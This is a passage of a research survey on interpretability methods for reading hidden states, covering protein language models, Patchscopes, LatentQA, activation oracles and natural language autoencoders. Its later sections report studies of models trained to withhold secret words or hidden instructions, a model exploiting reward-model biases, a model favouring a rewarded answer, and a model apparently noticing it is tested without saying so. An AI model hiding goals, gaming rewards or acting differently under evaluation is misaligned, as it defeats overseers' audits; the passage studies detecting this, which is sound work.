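The main difficulty is probably that fine-tuning groups many of π0.5's instruction states by scene, so the nearest neighbour may just be another moment at the same table. Searching only among episodes from other scenes would prevent this. The wrong-object trials, in which the instruction names one object and the robot reaches for another, would then make a good test. If the neighbours' labels match the named object in early layers and the one the robot reaches for in later layers, the search would show where the instruction loses its influence.

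## Protein models: reading states when the vocabulary is amino acids

Unlike π0.5's action expert, protein language models have an output vocabulary, but its tokens are amino acids instead of words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, nearly all from a standard set of 20, and biologists write the chain as a string of letters such as MGSNKSKP. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds and what the protein does in a cell.

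Developers train models on these strings much as they do on text. ESM-2 is a widely used family of such models, which range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that training hides about 15% of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. ESM-2 receives only sequences, but its hidden states also encode information about structure and function.

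A vocabulary projection cannot name that information. It can return "cysteine" for a position but not "binds zinc", because no token has that meaning. The top token is also one of only 20 options, so it conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Reading amino acids layer by layer

*From Words to Amino Acids* covers 26 models from seven families. ESM-2, ESM3 and Profluent-E1 learned to fill in masked amino acids, ProGen2 and ProGen3 to predict the next one, and DPLM and DPLM2 to denoise whole sequences. ESM3 and DPLM2 also accept a protein's structure as input. The researchers used the tuned lens for sequences and the logit lens for structures.

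The tuned lenses were trained on 435,458 sequences from the UniRef50 database, then applied to 40 other proteins. In the masked and diffusion models, predictions were read only at masked positions, where the model cannot copy the answer from its input. The measures at each layer were the KL divergence from the model's final distribution and the top-1 agreement, which is how often the lens and the full model ranked the same amino acid first.

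Top-1 agreement was often fairly high in early layers and stayed stable through much of the network, while the KL divergence fell mostly in later layers. The paper concludes that models often settle on their top amino acid well before the last layer, and that late layers mainly adjust the probabilities. It gives no typical depth at which models settle. The ESM-2 results fit this conclusion poorly, because agreement in the larger versions rises most in the final layers.

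High agreement in early layers may mean less with 20 options than with 50,000. A model with little evidence about a position tends to predict the amino acids that are much more common than others. Suppose the full model ranks leucine, the most common, first at 25% of masked positions. A lens that always returned leucine would reach 25% agreement without using the protein, and a tuned lens could learn to do this through its added vector. Comparing each layer with the best constant guess would show how much of the agreement depends on the particular protein.

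The researchers also skipped single layers at some positions and measured how the hidden states changed at others. In the largest ESM-2, skipping a layer in the second half often had little effect on those states. They see this as a sign that large protein models use their depth inefficiently. But a late layer could still be essential to the prediction at its own position, which this experiment would not detect.

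### Comparing the readings with laboratory results

Top-1 agreement compares a model only with itself. The same paper also tests the readings on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. For the masked models, the researchers masked the mutated position and calculated

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If a layer gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.03, the score is about −3.0, which predicts a harmful mutation. A new amino acid with a probability of 0.3 scores only −0.7. The researchers calculated these scores at every layer and correlated their ranking with the measured effects.

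In ESM-2, the correlation changed little over the first half of the network. In versions with at least 650 million parameters, it then rose and levelled off before the output. In ESM3, it stayed flat for about the first 60% of the layers. In those layers, the model's states for a protein's sequence closely resemble its states for the same protein's structure, but the two diverge afterwards. The researchers suggest that the early layers align the two kinds of input before the main computation begins.

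These scores came from each model's own output head, without a tuned lens. The flat early stretch may therefore show where the logit lens fails rather than where the information is missing. Repeating the test with the tuned lenses would distinguish between these explanations.

### Labelling neurons with sentences

Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) wrote English descriptions for individual ESM-2 neurons using an automated method in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*.

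1. Record how strongly each neuron responds to proteins sampled from UniProt, a database that also describes what many proteins do.
2. Show GPT-4.1-nano the proteins that activate a neuron most, along with their descriptions and calculated properties, and ask for several one-sentence labels.
3. Have another language model use each label to predict the neuron's activity on other proteins, and keep the label that predicts it best.

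One label reads "Strongly activates for flagellin proteins involved in bacterial flagellum structure." Because the method records one response per protein, these labels don't show which part of the protein the neuron responds to.

The researchers then used the labels to generate proteins with two small versions of ESM-2. Starting from a random sequence, they repeatedly masked some amino acids, raised the activity of neurons whose labels matched a desired property, and had the model fill in the masked positions. Raising neurons labelled with high molecular weight made the proteins heavier, and raising those labelled with low molecular weight made them lighter. Raising random neurons had no consistent effect.

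This shows that the labelled neurons influence the output, but weight is an easy property to change. Refilling masked positions leaves the length unchanged, so the weight can rise only if the replacement amino acids are heavier. A neuron that just favours tryptophan, the heaviest of the 20, would pass the test. Reversing the edit also increased the weight for both groups of neurons, so "high" and "low" do not behave like opposite ends of one scale.

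A zinc finger is a harder target because it requires particular amino acids at particular distances. It is a small fold held together by a zinc atom, and its usual pattern is

C – 2 to 4 others – C – 12 others – H – 3 to 5 others – H

where C is cysteine and H is histidine. Of 100 sequences generated with "zinc finger" neurons, one had the complete pattern. That is close to what chance would produce. The gaps allow nine versions of the pattern, each with a probability of 1/20⁴ at a given starting point. In 100 random sequences of 100 amino acids each, one would expect about 0.44 matches, which gives roughly a one in three chance of at least one. Extra cysteine would raise the odds further, and one of the near misses contained the string HCCCCACACF. Banerjee and colleagues also calculated that essentially none of their structurally steered proteins would fold.

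### Sparse autoencoders and known annotations

Sparse autoencoders can label single positions. *InterPLM* (2024) trained them on the hidden states of the smallest ESM-2, expanding 320 dimensions into 10,240 directions, called features. Some features matched known properties such as catalytic sites, zinc fingers and disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines).

Larger models seem to contain more of these properties. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked features against 476 annotated concepts from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt. A concept counted as captured if some feature matched its annotated positions with an F1 score above 0.5. The autoencoders captured 233 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, compared with 72 or 95 in the 8-million-parameter version, depending on the type of autoencoder.

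Public labels also exist for ESMC, a model that Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, its main autoencoder reads layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model and describes each position with 64 of 16,384 features. AI agents wrote a description for each feature. Biohub also provides a normalisation that multiplies a feature's activity by

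log(N / f)

where N is the number of proteins and f is the number in which the feature is active. A feature active in one protein in 1,000 gets three times the weight of one active in one in 10. This reduces the influence of features so common that they say little about a particular protein. (A similar weight could have made "background" count for less in the image study.)

Laboratory data give some independent support for labelled features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* counted the positions at which a mutation pushed a feature, such as one for a kinase domain, below its normal activity. Mutations that affected more positions caused greater loss of protein function in experiments. This does not test whether ESM-2 uses the feature. A harmful mutation might also disturb many unrelated features, and comparing each labelled feature with unlabelled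 ones of similar activity would help check for this.

### One hidden state, two readings

Nearest-neighbour reading can use the hidden states of annotated proteins as reference vectors. This invented example compares nearest-neighbour reading with vocabulary projection, without normalisation, in a model with three-dimensional hidden states. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0, 0) for cysteine, (0, 2, 0) for histidine and (0, 0, 0) for leucine. The reference vectors are (1, 0, 2) for a cysteine that binds zinc and (1, 0, −2) for a cysteine in a disulfide bond.

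| Hidden state | Cysteine | Histidine | Leucine | Cosine with zinc-binding cysteine | Cosine with disulfide cysteine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, 2) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.44 |
| (1.5, 0.5, −2) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.44 | 0.96 |

Vocabulary projection gives both states the same ranking because no unembedding vector uses the third coordinate. Nearest-neighbour reading separates them. In real models, states can differ in many more directions that the projection misses, because a linear readout onto 20 amino acids can respond to at most 20 directions, while ESMC's largest version has 2,560 dimensions.

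If the position is masked, the ranking shows which amino acid the model predicts, and anyone can check the prediction against the real sequence. The ranking doesn't explain why the model predicts cysteine there. The neighbour, a position where cysteine binds zinc, suggests a reason, but the only evidence is that the two positions have similar hidden states. Confirming that the protein binds zinc takes a laboratory experiment.

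A causal test could show whether the model uses this information. Researchers could mask the two histidines of a zinc finger, replace the hidden state at one of its cysteines with that of a disulfide-bonded cysteine, and check whether the model predicts histidine less strongly. If it does, the model was using something that distinguishes the two cysteines. As a control, researchers could swap in the hidden state of a cysteine from another zinc finger.

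### Searching among annotated proteins

Most existing searches compare whole proteins. *Embeddings from deep learning transfer GO annotations beyond homology* (Littmann, Heinzinger and colleagues, 2021) averaged the hidden states of SeqVec, an early protein language model, over all positions, then copied the annotations of the nearest annotated protein. The table compares this method with BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, on 3,328 proteins. Scores are the best F1 across confidence thresholds, in percent. The last column leaves out every reference protein that shares 20% or more of its sequence with the query.

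| Annotation | BLAST | Nearest hidden state | Nearest, dissimilar sequences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological process | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| Molecular function | 42 | 50 | 43 |
| Location in the cell | 46 | 57 | 53 |

The hidden states evidently contain information that a simple sequence comparison misses. For molecular function, though, the advantage over BLAST was within the margin of error once similar sequences were removed.

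One of their cases is YIL166C, an uncharacterised transporter from baker's yeast. A sequence search like BLAST would favour a mosquito smell and taste receptor, which shares 31% of its sequence. The nearest hidden state belongs to a yeast protein from the same family as YIL166C that transports nicotinic acid. A ranking of amino acids could not have suggested either protein. The match makes it plausible that YIL166C transports something similar, but does not establish that it carries nicotinic acid. Littmann and colleagues add that structural models of the two yeast proteins are almost identical, but this is weaker support than it seems because the software built both models from the same template.

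Averaging can hide a short but important stretch of the chain. Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues (2026), in *PROTOCOL*, keep a vector for every position instead. For each position in the query, their method finds the most similar position in the other protein, then adds up the similarities:

score(Q, T) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(qᵢ, tⱼ)

It found distantly related proteins better than methods that use one vector per protein. The method is close to LatentLens, but it ranks whole proteins instead of labelling positions. Storing the vectors of annotated positions, such as binding sites, would let it read single hidden states. Middle layers may be the best place to start. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) found related proteins about 6% more accurately by searching middle layers than by searching the last layer.

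### Function or shared ancestry

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually have similar sequences and often similar functions. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore retrieve many correct functions even if the hidden states encoded only each protein's family. That search would still help a biologist guess what an unknown protein does, but its success wouldn't show that the states encode function itself.

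Hidden states contain information about ancestry. In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) found detailed evolutionary relationships in models that read many related sequences at once, and showed that these models can separate such relationships from patterns caused by structure and function. Cosine similarity over the whole state combines all of these signals. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found both generic and family-specific features in ESM-2, so one could repeat a search using only the generic ones.

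The reference labels can add to the problem, since databases often copy annotations between similar sequences. When Littmann and colleagues kept only experimental annotations, their score for biological process fell from 37% to 31%.

Newer tools let users remove close relatives from the reference set. *FANTASIA suite* (Pérez-Canales, Domínguez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 127,546 proteins with experimental or manually supported annotations, which users can filter by species and sequence similarity. Filtering by species alone is not enough, because a search that excludes mouse proteins can still find their rat counterparts. The researchers also report that annotations are more reliable when several neighbours support them. But neighbours from one family may agree because they inherited the same function, in which case they are not independent evidence.

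Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*. They trained a classifier on ESMC's features to sort enzymes into seven broad classes by reaction type, leaving out one subclass at a time. It put 47.7% of the unseen enzymes in the right class, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short stretches of sequence. They give 14.3% as the chance level, but this assumes the classes are equal in size. Hydrolases make up 23% of their full data set, so always guessing "hydrolase" might do considerably better. Enzymes in different subclasses can also share an ancestor, so the test only partly controls for ancestry.

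A better test would use proteins that share a function but not an ancestor, or an ancestor but not a function. Chymotrypsin and subtilisin both cut other proteins using the same three amino acids, but they evolved separately. Lysozyme and alpha-lactalbumin are close relatives, but lysozyme breaks down bacterial cell walls and alpha-lactalbumin helps to make milk sugar. If the state at subtilisin's active site lies closer to chymotrypsin's active site than to other positions in chymotrypsin with the same amino acid, shared ancestry cannot explain the match. If lysozyme's nearest neighbour is alpha-lactalbumin even when unrelated enzymes that break down cell walls are available, the search is probably matching proteins by ancestry rather than function.

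## Language models trained to describe hidden states

A third group of methods inserts a hidden state from one model, the target, into a language model, the describer, which generates a description of it. The output is not limited to stored labels, as in nearest-neighbour search, or to individual tokens, as in vocabulary projection. The target and describer are usually copies of the same network, because a copy already uses the same coordinates for its hidden states.

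### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a version that needs no training.

1. Run the target model on a text and save one hidden state.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is".
3. Run the describer on this prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the hidden state at X with the saved one.
4. Let the describer continue the text.

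If the saved hidden state comes from "France" in a sentence about wine, the describing model may continue with "Paris", even though it never receives that sentence. The logit lens is the special case of this method in which the saved state is inserted after the last layer.

Full-sentence descriptions help most in early layers, where vocabulary projection works badly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and had it describe its hidden state at the last word. It described the state in the first two layers as "Country in the United Kingdom", in layer 5 as a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and in layer 6 as Diana herself, with her dates. The model evidently adds information from the rest of the name to the state at "Wales" over several layers.

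However, the describer's own layers can add information that is not in the state. If the description says "Paris", the state may encode only France, with the describer supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept this and claim only that the describer's remaining layers can decode the information from the state.

The method did significantly better than linear probes on six of 12 tasks testing facts and common knowledge in GPT-J. It named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But a probe can only choose among answers from its training data, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The scoring also favoured the method, which got one attempt for each layer where the hidden state could be inserted and needed only one correct answer.

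A later rerun suggests that the scoring matters a good deal. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried six of the tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Patchscopes averaged 38% with the generous rule but about 10% when they took the state from one layer and inserted it at one layer. (The first layer, which they used for this, may just be a poor place to insert it.)

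The wording of the second prompt also affects the output. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-4B using the average hidden state of a scientific document. When asked for the topic, the describer answered that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began "The following is a scientific abstract", the describer's continuations contained some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 degenerated into repeated text.

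### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

An ordinary language model never receives a state from its own middle layers as input, which is probably why it often handles one badly. Barez and colleagues explain that LatentQA addresses this by training the model that describes the states. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) compare this to training vision-language models to answer questions about images.

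To make a training example, Pan and colleagues give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and save hidden states while it processes the instruction or the conversation that follows. Another language model writes a question and answer about the target's behaviour. The describer then learns to produce the answer from the question and the saved states. The training set has 16,732 items. Pan and colleagues compare their describer with linear probes, but they took the probe scores from the Patchscopes study, which used a different target model.

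Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a much larger and more varied set of about a million examples. It combines the LatentQA questions with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the describer receives the states of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The saved state v goes in early in the network, by addition:

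h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the describer's own state at the placeholder. Dividing by |v| removes the length of the saved state, so only its direction matters, as with cosine similarity.

The main tests used models that had learned to withhold information. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues took hidden states from prompts that did not contain the word and asked the oracle for it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, and the best earlier method did so in 52%. On one of the three tests of this kind, methods that only prompt the model did better than the oracle.

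Oracles can also read the difference between two states. Karvonen and colleagues retrained models on bad advice about one narrow subject, such as risky investments, and subtracted each original model's states from the retrained model's. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers usually identified the subject of the bad advice. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as when it used an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

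Oracles make frequent mistakes, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the problems to the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task. Its revised recipe uses better conversations and text that the target model wrote, takes states from several layers and positions at once, and inserts them more strongly.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the state

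Question-and-answer training only works where researchers already know what a state should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The describer turns a hidden state h into a text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns that text back into a vector ĥ. They measure success by the share of variation explained:

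1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. The measure is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average.

Both models start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the resulting state lies in a different region from ordinary states, so a learned affine map has to move it into their region.

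Training has two stages. First, both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, which raises the explained share to about 0.3–0.4. Then the describer writes several descriptions of each state, and reinforcement learning trains it to favour the ones that give the best reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps learning meanwhile. On three Claude models, this second stage raised the explained share to 0.6–0.8.

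The method is closer to LatentLens than it first appears. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows, when both vectors have the same fixed length, the reconstruction error depends only on their cosine:

|h − ĥ|² = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

The describer learns to write the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original state. Krojer and colleagues did something similar without training a describer when they had GPT-4o rewrite phrases to bring them closer to a visual token.

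This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the describer generated a false statement that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions. Removing a true statement also damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average.

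The objective also rewards copying. A hidden state is determined by the text before it, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed it, so the full text would be an excellent description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out copying everything by limiting descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and training on longer texts, but a good reconstruction can still come largely from repeating the last dozen tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 0.64 of the variation. A describer that received the states of 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The quoting did not lower its scores on most other tests.

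### Whether the answer comes from the state

Suppose a describer receives the target model's hidden state at the word "Japan" and answers that the currency is the yen. The describer may have decoded "yen" from the state, or it may have decoded only the word "Japan" and supplied the currency from its own training. In the second case, the answer is evidence only of the target model's input.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text instead of the hidden states. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on the six kinds of facts.

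| Input and method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| States from all positions, LatentQA | 64 | 61 |
| State from one position, Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Original text, no hidden states | 64 | 68 |

The hidden states gave no advantage over the input text on these questions, so good scores cannot show that a describer extracts any information beyond that text.

They then tested whether a describer could recover the text from the hidden states. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its states at layer 15, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. Li and colleagues write that reconstructing the text first always beats describing the states when both methods use the same layer, but in their results LatentQA did better on athletes' sports (83% compared with 76%) and positions. Still, the states contain enough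 of the text to answer most of these questions.

The most direct test uses facts that the describer cannot know. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of fictional people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite food, and trained target models on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fit the names, so the describer can make a good guess from the name alone. The second version shuffles the attributes, and the third also uses invented ones. The describer was not trained on any of the three versions. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama.

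| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled attributes | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented attributes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LatentQA loses nearly all of its accuracy when the answers can't be guessed from names. Given states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, describers gave the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones, so they were apparently guessing from the name. Most of Patchscopes' 11.8% comes from favourite sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and many attempts.

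Li and colleagues also trained the describer on the invented facts. LatentQA then scored 24% on states from a target model that had been trained on the facts and 27% on states from one that had not. Patchscopes scored 35% and 37%, respectively. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right at least a tenth of the time. But the scores did not drop, as they should have, when the target model had not been trained on the facts.

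The zeros for invented attributes are weaker evidence against the describer than they seem. To succeed, it would have to write a made-up word it had never encountered. The hidden state may also not contain the answer yet, because a model that reads a person's name does not need to retrieve their favourite drink until someone asks about it.

### Facts that are not in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own set of 100 fictional people, using real foods and games in shuffled combinations. They trained the oracle only on states from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the facts, with a prompt that contained only a name.

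In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. In Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference. Linear probes reached only 25% in a related test, and the open models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the facts. A better control than the untrained oracle would be to run the trained oracle on states from the original model, which would measure how many answers come from guessing popular foods and sports.

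The secret words are stronger evidence that the oracle reads the hidden state. "Moon" was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on that model, so a correct answer must come from the state unless it was a lucky guess. But a model trained to hint at one word may represent that word much more prominently than an ordinary model represents an ordinary concept, and the oracle still failed in about four out of five cases.

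In a different kind of test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the hidden states. They examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 detects that it is being tested without mentioning it. They generated descriptions of the hidden states at 50 random positions in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions.

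Test questions are often easy to recognize, so a describer could infer from the text that the model is being tested. But the descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers added a direction for "being tested" to the model's states, and less often when they subtracted it. The prompts were the same, so the descriptions must depend on the states too. A describer can therefore detect an added signal, but this may be easier than detecting a belief the model formed by itself.

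Editing a description also changed the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a rule that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the states from both versions and added the difference at one position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the content described, but it does not answer Li and colleagues' objection, because the reward rule was in the prompt.

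In an audit, the same group used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Its training data included a fictional Oxford study of these biases. The describer sometimes named the study, although the text used to train it as a describer never did. But it had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already held information about the study, and signs of a chocolate recipe in the hidden state may have been enough to trigger it. The result is still useful to an auditor, but it does not show that the state contained the study. A describer that starts from the unaltered Haiku would be a fairer test, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that describers lose little accuracy when moved to a lightly retrained version of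 their model.

### Compared with nearest neighbours

A model trained to describe hidden states can express things that no stored phrase would. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, descriptions of its hidden states indicated that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. LatentLens could at best have returned phrases containing "Russian". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

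Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question to their own oracles shifted scores by about 10% in either direction, and that an oracle could use the question's contents to make up a plausible answer. They have more trust in descriptions produced without a question.

For small models, training an oracle takes about as much GPU time as building a LatentLens index. Training one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end GPU, slightly less than building the full index, while training one for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours. Patchscopes needs no preparation. Describers are slower to use than LatentLens because they generate their answers token by token. Describing 500 image patches at one layer in up to 500 tokens each could require 250,000 generated tokens, while a LatentLens search takes a fraction of a second per image. Short answers from an oracle take much less computation than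 full descriptions.

The clearest advantage of nearest-neighbour reading is that researchers can trace its mistakes. If LatentLens labels a patch of sky "ocean", a researcher can look up the stored phrase, check its similarity and remove it from the index to see which phrase is next closest. Trained describers leave no such record, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles don't show how their answers were produced. Researchers can partly make up for this by deleting a statement from a description and measuring the reconstruction, but the results are too noisy to settle individual cases.

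### Images, speech and latent reasoning

No one seems to have published a test of whether a describer trained only on hidden states from text can read states from images, speech or latent reasoning. The closest systems were all trained on the kind of state they read. An earlier system, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues count as a Patchscope, captions images by mapping an image model's states into a language model, but it learned that mapping from images. *LatentRAG* (2026) describes a model trained to write out its own latent reasoning steps as sentences.

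A language model may not learn to describe another model's hidden states well. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's states, it averaged 8% on the six kinds of facts, compared with over 60% when Llama described its own. Visual tokens should be easier to describe in one respect, because they pass through the same language model as the text. The large norms of their vectors should not matter either, since oracles use only the direction of a state.

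The controlled models of Krojer and colleagues would be a good place to start. Their language models stayed frozen, so an oracle trained on text in plain Qwen2-7B would fit the vision-language version without changes. The oracle's prompt gives the layer a state came from, but visual tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers, so both the true layer number and that of the text layer they resemble would be worth trying. A judge could then compare the oracle's description of each patch with the LatentLens phrases for it. The judge could also compare those phrases with descriptions of patches from other images, to measure how often a vague answer such as "an outdoor scene" passes.

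For speech, researchers could record the same sentence in an angry voice and a cheerful one, then ask the oracle about the speaker's mood. The words are identical, so an oracle that recovers only the transcript could do no better than chance.

Latent reasoning needs a different control, because a describer that recovers the numbers in a problem may do the arithmetic itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Testing the describer on problems that the target model gets wrong would show which it is doing. In the earlier example of the child's savings, the model arrived at 140 instead of 60. A describer that reads the final latent step should report 140, while one that solves the problem itself should report 60.
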